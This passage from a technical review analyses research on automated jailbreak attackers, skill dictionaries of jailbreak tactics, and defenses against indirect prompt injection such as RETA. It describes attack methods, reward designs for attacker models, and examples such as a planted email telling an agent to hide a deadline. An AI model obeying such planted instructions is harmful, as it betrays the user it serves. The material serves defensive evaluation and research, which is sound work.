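In final checks with newly written attacks, ADR fell to between 0.61 and 0.63 in the three runs. The attacker's first attempt succeeded on 85%, 58% and 77% of goals, up from between 0% and 4%. The attackers did not narrow steadily. In two runs, ADR first rose to 1.41 and 1.66, and no run met Tava's criterion for reduced diversity when checked a third and two thirds of the way through training. He decided to stop after seeing that ADR had fallen, which may make the final figures look more certain than they are.

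ADR depends on attack length as well as strategy. Attacks grew longer during training, and longer attacks tend to score as more alike. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, ADR was 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, so length explains part of the decline but probably not all of it.

ADR can also fall while an attacker keeps several strategies. The first and third runs both ended with an ADR of 0.63, but in the first, 79% of the successful attacks in the last update used a hypothetical framing. In the third, successes were spread over hypothetical framing (32%), harmless-looking backstories (30%), changes of format (19%) and attempts to override instructions (17%). A low ADR shows that attacks on a goal have become more alike, but two attackers with the same ADR could prepare a defender quite differently for unfamiliar strategies.

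### Where the narrowing begins

In his second study, Tava compared the usual co-training with two variants. One froze the defender, and the other co-trained both models but halved the attacker's learning rate. ASR in the table is the share of development attacks that succeeded against the original defender.

| Measure | Frozen defender | Co-trained | Co-trained, half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
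| ADR after 12 updates | 0.496 | 0.891 | 0.995 |
| ADR after 24 updates | 0.519 | 0.552 | 0.705 |
| ASR after 12 updates | 61.1% | 50.0% | 16.3% |
| ASR after 24 updates | 67.3% | 83.7% | 53.4% |

After 12 updates, co-training appeared to have preserved most of the attacker's variety, but after 24 the co-trained attacker was almost as narrow as the one that faced a frozen defender. Tava concludes that updating the defender delayed the narrowing without preventing it. Liu and colleagues also found that an attacker narrowed quickly against a fixed defender, but theirs stayed varied in self-play. The delay may partly reconcile the two sets of results, because their self-play attacker might have narrowed with more training. But it might have stayed varied, since their method, reward and training data all differ from Tava's.

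Lowering the attacker's learning rate does not seem to fix the narrowing. After 12 updates, the slower attacker's attacks were still varied, mainly because it had learned little. When Tava compared checkpoints at which 40% to 50% of attacks succeeded, average ADR was 0.75 for the slower attacker, 0.93 for the ordinary co-trained one and 0.68 for the one trained against the frozen defender, though each average covers at most four checkpoints.

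Each variant had only one run, and all three used the same random seed. The frozen and co-trained variants had identical settings until the defender's first update, which came after the second attacker update, yet their ADRs already differed by 0.16 at that point. In the first study, the three co-trained runs had ADRs of 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 after 12 updates, so the co-trained variant's 0.891 was unusually high. The frozen variant's 0.496 is still well below all four, so a real delay is plausible, but it is probably smaller than the gap in the table.

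Tava suggests that the attacker narrows because some attacks succeed more often from the outset, and a success-only reward then makes those attacks more common. He compared each attack in the records of all three variants with the most similar attack on the same goal from the previous round. If the earlier attack had succeeded, the new one was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed. Successful attacks were also more alike than the full set in every round, including the first.

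By the last four rounds of ordinary co-training, between 83% and 88% of the attacks in each round began with the same four words. Attacks with the most common opening had positive advantages at first. Later, their average advantage was close to zero and that of the other attacks was negative, much as in the late group of the example above. A modest difference in success was apparently enough for one opening to displace most of the others. Over the last six rounds, attacks with the common opening succeeded 62% of the time against the current defender, while the other attacks still succeeded 52% of the time.

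These records show only an association, because Tava did not change the reward to see whether the attacker stayed varied, or measure whether each update made particular successful attacks more likely. In the three earlier runs, strategies that were overrepresented among successes in one round showed little or no tendency to grow in the next, whereas his explanation would predict a stronger one. The initial difference in success could also come from the judge's preferences, a weakness in Phi-4-mini or the attacks themselves. The attacks randomly selected for each update were as varied as the full set, which is good evidence against one technical explanation, that the selection favored the common pattern.

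Neither study tested the defender on held-out strategies. Tava also did not score the test goals he had set aside. He measured the attacker's progress against the original defender, so those figures don't measure how well the trained one resists attacks. In the co-trained variant, 57% to 65% of training attacks still succeeded against the current defender in the last four rounds. Each defender update was only about 12 small steps, and the defender had not learned to block even the attacks it saw most. To test whether a narrow attacker produces a narrow defense, an experimenter would first need a defender that resists the attacker it trained with, as AdvGRPO's did, and would then need to vary the range of attacks the attacker uses.

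## Holding out later attacks: Adversarial Déjà Vu

Co-training depends on the attacker to keep finding new strategies. A developer could instead gather already published strategies, which would be enough if later attacks mostly reuse them. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) argue for the hypothesis that new jailbreaks largely recombine skills from earlier ones.

A skill is a reusable tactic inside an attack. It is usually narrower than a strategy, and one attack may combine several skills. One example, from the project page for *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, is the academic pretext. It appears in both PAP, an attack built on persuasion techniques, and AutoDAN-Turbo, the attacker that discovers strategies by itself.

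The hypothesis helps a defender only if earlier skills describe later attacks and a model trained on those skills resists the later attacks. The first condition can hold without the second. For example, Nasr and colleagues' search attack broke most defenses with what appeared to be known strategies. Dabas and colleagues test the first condition with a dictionary of skills and the second with a training method.

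### From 32 papers to a dictionary of skills

Building and testing the dictionary took four steps:

1. Dabas and colleagues gathered attacks from 32 papers that appeared between November 2022 and November 2024.
2. An automated pipeline extracted the skills that the attacks use to disguise harmful requests, 16,901 in all.
3. They compressed the skills into a dictionary of about 397 entries, which they call primitives. Language models wrote a readable description of each.
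4. They expressed each skill from a later attack as a combination of a few primitives, and scored how well those primitives explained it.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar procedure for prompt injections, where the dictionary serves as a training reward. A model converts each description into a vector of numbers that represents its meaning. Dictionary learning then looks for a smaller set of vectors that can be combined to approximate all the others.

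Let x be the vector for one skill, D the dictionary, with one column for each entry, and α the list of weights on the entries. Mairal, Bach and colleagues (2009), in *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding*, give the usual objective, which the program makes as small as possible by choosing α:

½‖x − Dα‖² + λ‖α‖₁

Dα is the weighted sum of the entries, so the first term is half the squared distance between the skill and its reconstruction. In the second term, ‖α‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. This penalty gives many entries a weight of exactly zero, which makes the combination sparse. A larger λ makes the weights smaller but the reconstruction less accurate.

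To learn the dictionary, the program sums this objective over all the skills and optimizes both D and the weights. Doubling the length of a column of D would halve the weight it needs, which would shrink the penalty without improving how well the dictionary describes the skills. Mairal and colleagues therefore limit the length of every column to 1. Optimizing D and the weights together is hard, but optimizing either one while the other stays fixed is manageable, so a common approach is to alternate between them.

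Suppose a dictionary has three entries, for fiction, expert role and fixed format, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. A fourth direction, translation, has no entry. A new skill has the vector (0.7, 0.7, 0.1, 0), and λ is 0.2. The table compares four ways of explaining the new skill.

| Entries used | Weights | First term | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
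| Fiction | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.270 | 0.100 | 0.370 |
| Fiction and expert role | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.045 | 0.200 | 0.245 |
| All three | 0.7, 0.7, 0.1 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

The best explanation combines fiction and expert role. Using all three entries reproduces the skill exactly, but the third entry increases the penalty by more than it reduces the error.

Suppose a skill is mostly translation, with the vector (0.3, 0, 0, 0.95). Giving fiction a weight of 0.1 minimizes the total, but only lowers it from 0.496 to 0.491. The dictionary explains almost none of this skill, yet fiction would still top a list of the closest entries. A separate check is therefore needed to determine whether the listed entries account for the skill.

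He and colleagues have a language model make that decision. The learned entries are only lists of numbers, so they first find the five skills that contribute most to reproducing each entry and have a model summarise those skills as a name and an explanation. For a new attack, a judge model reads the attack, a description of its strategy, and the explanations of up to five entries with the largest weights. It checks which essential parts of the strategy the entries cover and gives an explainability score from 1 to 5. They took this scoring scheme from earlier work on jailbreaks, apparently that of Dabas and colleagues.

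### How well earlier skills explain later ones

Adversarial Déjà Vu built its dictionary from attacks published before 15 August 2024 and used it to explain the skills in attacks published after that date. The earlier period covers about 21 months and the later one about three.

The project page gives the compression as about 35-fold, although 16,901 skills divided by 397 entries is about 43. The difference would make sense if the dictionary covers only the skills from before the cut-off. That would mean there were roughly 13,900 earlier skills and 3,000 later ones.

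On average, explaining a later skill took about five to seven primitives. As Dabas and colleagues added more attacks to the dictionary, the explainability score rose and then levelled off at about 4.3 to 4.4. They interpret this as a sign that later attacks contained less and less that was new to the dictionary.

An average that high can still hide low scores. If the scale runs from 1 to 5, as in He and colleagues' version, an average of 4.35 could come from 84% of skills scoring 5 and 16% scoring 1. The real scores are probably less extreme, but an attacker needs only one skill that the defense has not covered, so the low scores matter more to a defender than the average does.

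The rise in the score is weaker evidence than it seems, because a larger dictionary should fit almost any set of descriptions better, including ones unrelated to jailbreaks. New entries can have a weight of zero, so adding them can never make the best value of the objective worse. A reasonably close match using only five to seven of the 397 primitives is not hard to find, since there are about 80 billion ways to choose five. The plateau fits the hypothesis better, though a judge that seldom gives a 5 would also produce one.

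Three months is also a short time for new skills to appear. Researchers build on one another's attacks, and people often share a trick online before it appears in a paper, so some of the "later" skills may be older than their publication dates. The hypothesis could still hold for published attacks, but this limits how far ahead the result can be projected. The latest papers in the analysis date from November 2024, before X-Teaming and most of the co-trained attackers.

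### Whether the naming makes attacks look familiar

Describing attacks in words could make later ones seem more familiar than they are, because a language model will tend to describe an unfamiliar trick in familiar terms, such as framing or obfuscation. A dictionary with only the broad entry "presents a harmful request as something else" would explain nearly every jailbreak but would be useless for training. The real dictionary is much finer, with 397 entries, but its value depends on how specific the descriptions are.

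The date split does not prevent this, because it controls only which attacks go into the dictionary, not what is in the naming model's training data. If that model was trained after August 2024, its data may include descriptions of the later attacks, and it could then describe earlier skills in words that happen to suit the later ones. A judge that is given candidate entries and asked how well they fit may also be biased toward finding a connection.

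The published work offers some protection against these problems. The scores rose as the dictionary grew, whereas a judge that rated everything as familiar would have given high scores from the start. In He and colleagues' study, a similar score fell while an attacker was earning rewards for unfamiliar strategies, so judges of this kind can tell some attacks apart. The project page for *Adversarial Déjà Vu* also shows examples of later skills beside their matched primitives, with definitions and weights, so readers can decide whether the matches are convincing.

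Readers can use these examples to inspect the matching, but not to estimate its error rate. People who know only the earlier attacks could estimate the error rate by rating a mix of real matches and randomly chosen primitives, without being told which are which. Another control would be to score descriptions of ordinary writing techniques against the same dictionary. If those also scored around 4, the 4.3 for later jailbreaks would mean very little.

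### Training on combinations of skills

The stronger test of the hypothesis is to build a defense from the dictionary and see whether it works, because a successful attack counts against the defense even if its description sounds familiar. For this, Dabas and colleagues developed Adversarial Skill Compositional Training (ASCoT), which selects several primitives and rewrites a plain harmful request to use them together. One published example combines a request for executable code with a story that invokes authority. The model then learns to resist these combinations instead of a fixed collection of published attacks.

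A developer could generate all 78,606 possible pairs of the 397 primitives. There are more than ten million sets of three, so for longer combinations the model has to generalise from a sample. Dabas and colleagues found that training on simple attacks, which combined few primitives, did not prepare a model for sophisticated ones. That required training on combinations of more primitives.

Adversarial Déjà Vu applies ASCoT to Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B. Both models came out before the cut-off date, so neither could have learned about the later attacks from its original training data. The abstract reports substantially better robustness to unseen attacks, including multi-turn jailbreaks, with low over-refusal, but gives no attack success rates. According to the project page, ASCoT lowered harmfulness on both models compared with other defenses.

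An ASCoT-trained model also did better than OpenAI's o4-mini on most families of attack, with a similar rate of over-refusal, and was competitive with a reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models have since replaced o4-mini and Sonnet 4. The results show that a small open model can reach a useful level of robustness, but the three models differ in so many ways that this is only weak evidence that combining skills was the reason. Comparisons with defenses trained on the same base models are better evidence for that.

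The claim about multi-turn attacks is more surprising, since Self-RedTeam's training on single messages gave little protection against X-Teaming. One possible reason is that the dictionary already contained multi-turn skills. Crescendo, which escalates gradually, appeared several months before the cut-off. A multi-turn attack published after the cut-off could therefore rely on a skill that ASCoT had already trained the model to resist.

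Dabas and colleagues also separate the variety of skills from the amount of data, and conclude that wider skill coverage, not just more data, is the key to resisting new attacks. Earlier comparisons could not separate the two. XGuard-Train, for instance, was both larger and more varied than SafeMTData. If they are right, a developer whose dataset is already full of role play would gain little from another 10,000 role-play prompts, but could gain a lot from a few hundred prompts that use a missing skill.

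This result has two possible explanations. Training on more skills may teach a model to recognise the harmful request under any disguise, even one that is not in the dictionary. Or each added skill may simply make it more likely that the training includes the particular skills used in the test attacks. The hypothesis predicts this second effect, which is still useful but gives no protection against a skill that is missing from the dictionary. An experimenter could tell the two explanations apart by removing a group of related skills from the training and testing only on attacks that need them.

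### Slow drift and sudden change

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, a separate group (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested a defense on later jailbreaks that circulated among users. They collected about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data to filter incoming prompts, then left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

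We would expect such slow decay if people mostly recombine familiar skills. Retraining the detector every week on its own predictions, with no new human labels, was enough to keep up with new jailbreaks. At a threshold that flagged only 0.1% of harmless prompts, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, while the fixed one caught 95.8%.

Part of the slowness comes from how Piet and colleagues built the dataset. They took 76 jailbreak templates from a website where users voted for the ones that worked, and drew ten a day according to popularity, pairing each with a different harmful request. This produced 3,000 jailbreaks, so the average template appears about 39 times. Many of the later test prompts therefore use a template that may already have appeared in the first month, so the detector's miss rate on new templates is probably higher than 5.5%.

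Piet and colleagues then tried two automated attacks that were absent from the data, GCG and AutoDAN. Among prompts that drew a harmful response, even the retrained detector caught just 14% of GCG's and 10% of AutoDAN's. GCG had been public since July 2023, in the middle of the period the dataset covers, so its date cannot explain the failure on GCG. The detector had learned from jailbreaks that people wrote and shared, and GCG's nonsense suffixes look nothing like them. A dictionary of named skills might also miss these suffixes, since it is hard to say what tactic a string of nonsense uses.

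They also built a monitor that tests a suspected jailbreak's effect on a model, regardless of how the prompt looks. It extracts the jailbreak from the prompt, attaches other harmful requests to it, and checks whether the model complies with them. The monitor caught 79% of GCG's harmful prompts and 51% of AutoDAN's, but it was less accurate than the retrained detector on the familiar jailbreaks.

A hold-out by date can therefore give a reassuring result merely because the source of the attacks stayed the same, or a poor one because the source changed. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) addresses this problem in a study of encoded jailbreaks against models that read images. The defense tries to recover the hidden request and screen it again. Its designers finalized it on 31 May 2026 and added four attacks to their tests on 16 July. All four use images, while five of the seven earlier attacks use text,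 so the use of images could have caused any difference between early and late results. The designers therefore also compared the new attacks with only the two earlier image attacks. The defense's measured benefit held up for eight of ten combinations of safety filter and target model, on both the old and new image attacks.

The four added attacks came from published work, so the designers may already have known about them. Dabas and colleagues' cut-off is stricter in this respect because it is based on publication date.

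### How independent a new attack is

If the Déjà Vu hypothesis holds, a developer can protect a model against attacks that nobody has written yet by checking which of the dictionary's 397 skills are missing from the training data and adding them. A single narrow attacker would supply only a few of those skills.

If the same hypothesis is right, many held-out tests are weaker evidence. An attack with a new name, a later date and a different author may consist entirely of skills that the defense was trained on. A low ASR then shows only that the defense can handle a new combination of those skills. TRACE's test on FITD has this weakness because FITD resembles one of TRACE's training attackers.

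To help measure the overlap, a tester could build a dictionary from the defense's own training attacks, score each held-out attack against it, and report ASR separately for attacks the dictionary explains well and those it explains poorly. A defense that had only learned to resist the skills in its training attacks would do well on the first group and badly on the second, and an average over both would hide the difference.

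## Prompt-injection defense trained on one learned attacker: the RETA study

Dabas and colleagues used their dictionary of skills to compose training attacks. RETA (reasoning-enabled task alignment; He et al.), which defends agents against indirect prompt injection, uses a similar dictionary to reward an automated attacker for trying unfamiliar strategies. The reward followed a pilot experiment in which He et al. trained an agent on attacks from one learned attacker, RL-Hammer. A held-out family of attacks then succeeded more often than before. One would expect this after training on a narrow attacker, but most of the pilot's other figures suggest the opposite.

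### Why ignoring the injection is not enough

Indirect prompt injection works because an agent receives both the user's request and its tools' output as text, so an instruction that an attacker planted in a web page can look much like one from the user.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email tells the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the agent complies, the user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline. In the study's public contest, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants knew which tool call they had to trigger, but real attackers often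 would not.

Real websites now carry such instructions. The security company Zscaler found a page with hidden instructions for agents to pay a license fee in cryptocurrency, according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*. Four of the 26 models Zscaler tested on the page made the payment. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), Google found 32% more malicious injections on the public web in February 2026 than in November 2025, but neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint saw sophisticated campaigns.

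An agent could avoid every injection by stopping whenever it read something suspicious, but then anyone could halt the user's work by planting suspicious text. He and colleagues therefore report utility under attack and benign utility as well as ASR. They calculate ASR over cases that each pair one user task with one injected task. Utility under attack is the share of those cases in which the agent completes the user's task, and benign utility is the share of user tasks it completes when nobody attacks.

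Attack success rate (ASR) alone can be a misleading measure of a defense. The PromptGuard filter cut the ASR of one static attack on a Qwen3-4B agent from 25.7% to 0%, but under that attack the agent completed only 17.9% of user tasks with the filter, compared with 46.0% without it.

### RL-Hammer

*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) describes RL-Hammer, an attacker built by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO, the method AdvGRPO also uses. For each injected task, the attacker writes eight injections, and a program checks whether the agent took the intended action with the right parameters. The attacker gets a reward only when an injection succeeds.

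Against a well-defended agent, all eight injections usually fail, so the attacker learns nothing. Wen and colleagues therefore trained it on a robust target and an easy one at the same time:

| Injection succeeds against | Reward |
|---|---|
| Both targets | 1 |
| The robust target only | α |
| The easy target only | 1 − α |
| Neither | 0 |

*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), which used RL-Hammer to test another defense, gave the robust target three times the weight of the easy one (α = 0.75). An injection that fooled only the easy target earned 0.25, which was enough to guide the attacker until it found one that also worked on the robust target. Wen and colleagues also removed the usual penalty for straying from the original language model. The penalty had slowed the attacker's progress, but it also discourages an attacker from putting all its probability on a few outputs, so an attacker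 trained without it is probably more likely to settle on a narrow set of injections.

On 100 test cases from the InjecAgent benchmark, RL-Hammer's attack success rate was 98% against GPT-4o and 72% against GPT-5. Each attacker tended to settle on one pattern. One put the same polite sentences before and after every injected task, and Wen and colleagues point out that anyone could reuse those sentences without running the attacker. The patterns did not always transfer between models. An attacker trained against GPT-5-mini succeeded in 92% of cases against that model but in none against GPT-5.

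Runs with different random seeds produced different patterns, so several runs together may cover more than one run does. Getting variety from a single attacker was harder. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the attacker for injections that a language-model judge rated as less similar, the similarity rating fell from 0.96 to 0.00 and the attack success rate (ASR) stayed at 98%. But when they read the injections from their tests of such rewards, they often found the same strategy with superficial changes.

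### The pilot experiment

He et al. began with a set of static attacks and added injections that RL-Hammer had generated against Qwen3-4B. In their version of RL-Hammer, an injection earned a reward only if the agent completed both the injected task and the user's task. They had the model rewrite the hijacked runs as safe demonstrations, then trained it to imitate them.

They tested the agent on AgentDojo, the benchmark of office and travel tasks that Nasr and colleagues also used. For unseen attacks, they used five families of static attack, with 420 cases each. One family shares its name with the InjecAgent benchmark. For the adaptive test, they used a genetic search modelled on the search attack of Nasr and colleagues, with 40 cases.

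| Measure | Undefended | After pilot training |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, InjecAgent family | 25.7% | 30.7% |
| ASR, average of the five static families | 33.3% | 19.6% |
| ASR, genetic search | 57.5% | 40.0% |
| User tasks completed under static attack | 44.5% | 40.8% |
| User tasks completed without attack | 61.9% | 49.5% |

The training reduced the average attack success rate over the static families by 41%, and the genetic search succeeded in 16 cases instead of 23. He et al. write that the training failed to improve robustness to held-out strategies, but they cite the rise on InjecAgent, the only family on which the training did harm.

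The rise on InjecAgent is also uncertain. It amounts to 21 more hijacked cases out of 420, from one training run. If the two results were independent samples, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in nine. InjecAgent is also one of five families, and checking more families makes it more likely that one of them gets worse by chance.

But the improved average is weaker evidence of generalisation than it looks. RL-Hammer's injections had concentrated on two templates, ImportantMsgs. and ToolKnow. in He and colleagues' naming, and both are among the five "unseen" families. Their ASRs on the undefended agent were 27.4% and 41.9%, which add up to 69.3 points. The five families' ASRs fell by about 68 points in total. If the training had blocked the two templates completely, the total for the other three would have barely changed, with InjecAgent up by 5 points and the remaining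 two down by about 4 between them. The average alone cannot rule out this result, which would be a clear case of a defense overfitted to its attacker.

The result under the genetic search does not depend on those two templates, so it is better evidence that some of the protection carried over. However, attack success may have fallen partly because the agent became less capable. The trained agent completed 12 fewer of the 97 tasks when it was not under attack, and an agent that fails more often at the user's tasks may also fail more often at the attacker's.

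Another weakness of the comparison is its baseline. He et al. describe the pilot as adding RL-Hammer's attacks to a set of static ones, so the natural baseline is an agent trained on the static attacks alone. But the "before" figures exactly match those of the undefended agent, including the 25.7% on InjecAgent, so the pilot measures the effect of all the training together. In a later experiment, an agent trained only on static attacks had an average ASR of 26.0% on static attacks and an ASR of 50.0% under the genetic search. Both figures are worse than the pilot agent's, which suggests that RL-Hammer's narrow attacks helped, but the comparison is loose because the later agent learned by reinforcement learning instead of imitation.

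*ToolHazard* (2026) examined the same question more directly by training a defense on three injection strategies and testing it on three others, including multi-turn injection. It reports that this defense did almost as well as one trained on all six. The result is a reason to doubt that narrow training always leaves an agent vulnerable to other strategies, although three strategies chosen by people may already be broader than what RL-Hammer found.

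### Rewarding strategies the dictionary explains poorly

RETA's attacker earns a reward for strategies that its dictionary cannot yet explain. Training runs for 250 steps in five windows of 50, and in each window it works like this:

1. The attacker writes an injection, and the undefended agent acts on it.
2. A language model names the strategy behind the injection, and the judge gives it an explainability score from 1 to 5 against the dictionary's 32 entries.
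3. The attacker receives separate rewards for success, for an unfamiliar strategy, and for putting its reasoning in the right format, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.
4. At the end of the window, the program adds the successful strategies that scored 1 or 2 to its archive and learns a new dictionary from it.

The reward for an unfamiliar strategy is

r_div = 1 − (score − 1)/4

A strategy with a score of 2, which the dictionary barely explains, earns 0.75. If it succeeds, it enters the archive. Once the new dictionary explains it fully, repeating it earns nothing from this reward, even if it still works. Rewording the injection should not help either, because the judge compares strategies rather than sentences.

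The attacker could still exploit r_div, which it earns whether or not the injection succeeds. Failed strategies never enter the archive, so an odd strategy that never works would keep earning the full r_div. The larger weight on success discourages this, and only successful injections go into the defender's training data, so useless strategies would waste the attacker's attempts more than they would harm the defense. The naming model, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, might also give an old strategy a new name.

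Diversity rewards can also destabilise training. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), adding a diversity reward sometimes produced an attacker whose attacks were more varied and succeeded more often outside its training domain, but other runs collapsed and produced very poor attackers.

He and colleagues tested their reward by running RL-Hammer with and without it. For each 50-step phase, they trained a new defender on that phase's attacks and tested it on ChatInject, a held-out attack that imitates the markers separating speakers in a conversation. They also scored how familiar each phase's strategies were on a scale from 0 to 1, using a fixed dictionary learned from the pilot's attacks.

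| Measure | Without reward, first phase | Without reward, last phase | With reward, first phase | With reward, last phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity of strategies | 0.797 | 0.860 | 0.777 | 0.659 |
| ASR of ChatInject | 20% | 25% | 50% | 20% |

The familiarity scores support the reward, since the attacker drifted towards known strategies without it and away from them with it. The ASRs are harder to interpret. ASR fell by 30 points with the reward, but mostly because it started so high. The first defender trained with the reward was no better than no defense, as the undefended agent's ASR under ChatInject was 46.2%. By the last phase, the two defenders differed by only five points, 20% against 25%.

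The bad start is also evidence against familiarity as the explanation. In the first phase, the two attackers had nearly the same familiarity scores, yet one defender's ASR was 20% and the other's was 50%. Something else must have caused that 30-point difference, perhaps chance or how many attacks had succeeded by then. The difference at the end was only 5 points. The test set may be small, since all four ASRs are multiples of 5%. If it had 40 cases, the final difference would be two cases. Repeating both runs with several seeds would show whether the reward makes a dependable difference.

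### Checking each action against the user's task

In the other half of RETA, He and colleagues train the agent to compare its own next action with the user's request, because the attacker cannot change that request. Most defenses instead look for signs of an injection in the retrieved text, which an attacker can reword to remove those signs.

Before each tool call, the agent writes out its reasoning, and a judge checks that the agent has pointed out any attempt to redirect it in the latest tool output and that its planned tool calls follow from the user's task alone. For example, if the user asks for a list of recent payments and one payment's description contains an order to change its recipient, the agent may read the description but should not change the recipient, because that does not follow from a request for a list.

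He and colleagues first taught the agent this form of reasoning with 2,000 examples. The examples came from runs in which a static attack had hijacked the agent but the agent had still finished the user's task, so refusing outright would have left that task undone. They then trained the agent with reinforcement learning on the attacks that RETA's attacker had collected. The agent earned up to 1 point for rejecting the injected task, 1 for completing the user's task and 0.5 for sound reasoning.

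They also trained agents with only some of these parts. The next table combines two of their experiments. ASR is measured by case in both columns, and the genetic search again covered 40 cases.

| Training of the Qwen3-4B agent | ASR, five static families | ASR, genetic search | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| Static attacks only | 26.0% | 50.0% | 44.3% |
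| Pilot | 19.6% | 40.0% | 49.5% |
| Pilot method with reasoning | 4.19% | 27.5% | 54.6% |
| RETA's generated attacks, without reasoning | 4.19% | 17.5% | 55.7% |
| Full RETA | 2.90% | 7.50% | 60.8% |

Adding reasoning to the pilot's method cut static ASR by almost four fifths, apparently without changing the narrow set of attacks. If so, a defense can learn much more from narrow attacks than the pilot agent did. The genetic search still hijacked the agent trained with reasoning on narrow attacks in 11 of 40 cases, compared with seven for the agent trained on RETA's attacks without reasoning. RETA's wider range of attacks may have helped more against an adaptive attacker, but the gap of four cases is small and the training methods differed.

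Comparing these agents does not isolate the effect of the diversity reward. RETA's generated attacks differ from the static attacks in number and strength as well as variety, and full RETA also adds reasoning and rewards for several objectives. There is no comparison with a version of full RETA trained without the diversity reward. The choice of reinforcement-learning algorithm also affected the results. With the rest of the pipeline fixed, ChatInject's ASR was 2.4% under the chosen algorithm and between 5.6% and 8.8% under three others.

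The agent with reasoning and the agent trained on RETA's attacks have the same static ASR, 4.19%, and the same utility under static attack, 51.2%, although their other results differ. He and colleagues do not explain the match. It could be a coincidence between two separately trained agents, but a copying error seems at least as likely, so both of these intermediate rows are doubtful.

### The six adaptive attacks

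For the main test, He and colleagues trained RETA on shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks and tested it on AgentDojo's Slack, banking, workspace and travel tasks. They compared it with seven other defenses, of which Meta SecAlign did best. The adaptive tests used the same 40 cases for every defense on a given model, so each case counts for 2.5 percentage points.

| Attack | Qwen3-4B, undefended | Qwen3-4B, Meta SecAlign | Qwen3-4B, RETA | Llama-3.1-8B, undefended | Llama-3.1-8B, Meta SecAlign | Llama-3.1-8B, RETA |
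|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 25.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 20.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Strategy | 32.5% | 15.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| Genetic search | 57.5% | 25.0% | 7.5% | 35.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |
| AutoInject | 35.0% | 12.5% | 0% | 17.5% | 0% | 5.0% |
| RL-Hammer | 17.5% | 5.0% | 0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| PISmith | 25.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Average | 32.1% | 12.5% | 2.92% | 14.2% | 5.00% | 3.75% |

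RETA's averages of 2.92% on Qwen3-4B and 3.75% on Llama correspond to 7 and 9 hijackings in 240 tests each. Meta SecAlign allowed 30 on Qwen3-4B, so RETA's advantage there is clear. On Llama it allowed 12, only three more than RETA, and the whole difference came from the genetic search attack. According to He and colleagues, successful attacks on the Qwen agent took a median of 19 iterations against RETA and 11 against Meta SecAlign. The median of 19 is based on at most seven successes, and an iteration means something different for each attack.

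Most of the six attacks were weak. He et al. chose cases in which at least one static attack from their warm-up set had hijacked the undefended agent, so an attacker that tried those static attacks in turn should succeed in nearly all 40 cases. The adaptive attacks had an average success rate of only 32.1% on undefended Qwen3-4B and 14.2% on undefended Llama.

RL-Hammer is the clearest example. Wen and colleagues trained their attacker on about 99,000 injections (310 cases, eight injections each, 40 passes), and it reached an ASR of 100% against Llama-3.1-8B on the InjecAgent benchmark. In the RETA study, He and colleagues trained a new attacker for each case with only 80 queries, and it hijacked undefended Llama in two of 40 cases. They also used a harder benchmark, AgentDojo, on which Wen and colleagues reached only 51% against GPT-4o. *PISmith* (2026) likewise reports that RL-Hammer does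 less well on hard tasks, such as those with long documents. On Qwen3-4B, RETA lowered RL-Hammer's ASR to 0%, but the rate without the defense was only 17.5%, or seven cases. This result does not show how RETA would do against an attacker trained at full length. *Heads of Security* (2026), which tested another defense, trained its RL-Hammer attackers on all 310 cases.

The genetic search was the most demanding of the six, but it was limited to 200 queries per case and used a 4-billion-parameter model to write its injections. Nasr and colleagues' search attack, with four times that budget, succeeded against the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign in 96% of scenarios. In the RETA study, the ASR against Meta SecAlign was 25% and 20%. The base models differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a stronger search would probably find more weaknesses in RETA too.

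The static tests are larger and support the same conclusion. Over the five held-out families, RETA's average ASR was 2.90% on Qwen3-4B and 1.76% on Llama, slightly below Meta SecAlign's 3.52% and 2.67%. He and colleagues kept these families out of the examples that warmed up RETA's attacker. The attacker may still have used them during training, because RL-Hammer had arrived at two of the five in the pilot. Testers therefore have to check the attacks that a learned attacker generates during training as well as the examples it started from.

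On ASB, another benchmark, RETA's static ASR was 9.1%, compared with 16.2% for Meta SecAlign and 58.6% for the undefended agent. Three of ASB's five attack families share names with families in the warm-up set, so this test mainly holds out the tasks and tools.

*CoDeL* (2026), a defense that evolves together with its attacker, was tested more demandingly, on two attack suites that adapt their injections to the defense. Its attack success rate, apparently counted over cases, was 8.1% on AutoDojo and 12.4% on ASPI, compared with 18.9% and 17.5% for Meta SecAlign. Both suites build on AgentDojo, where CoDeL had trained, so it had probably seen the tasks before, though the attacks were new.

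### The cost in completed tasks

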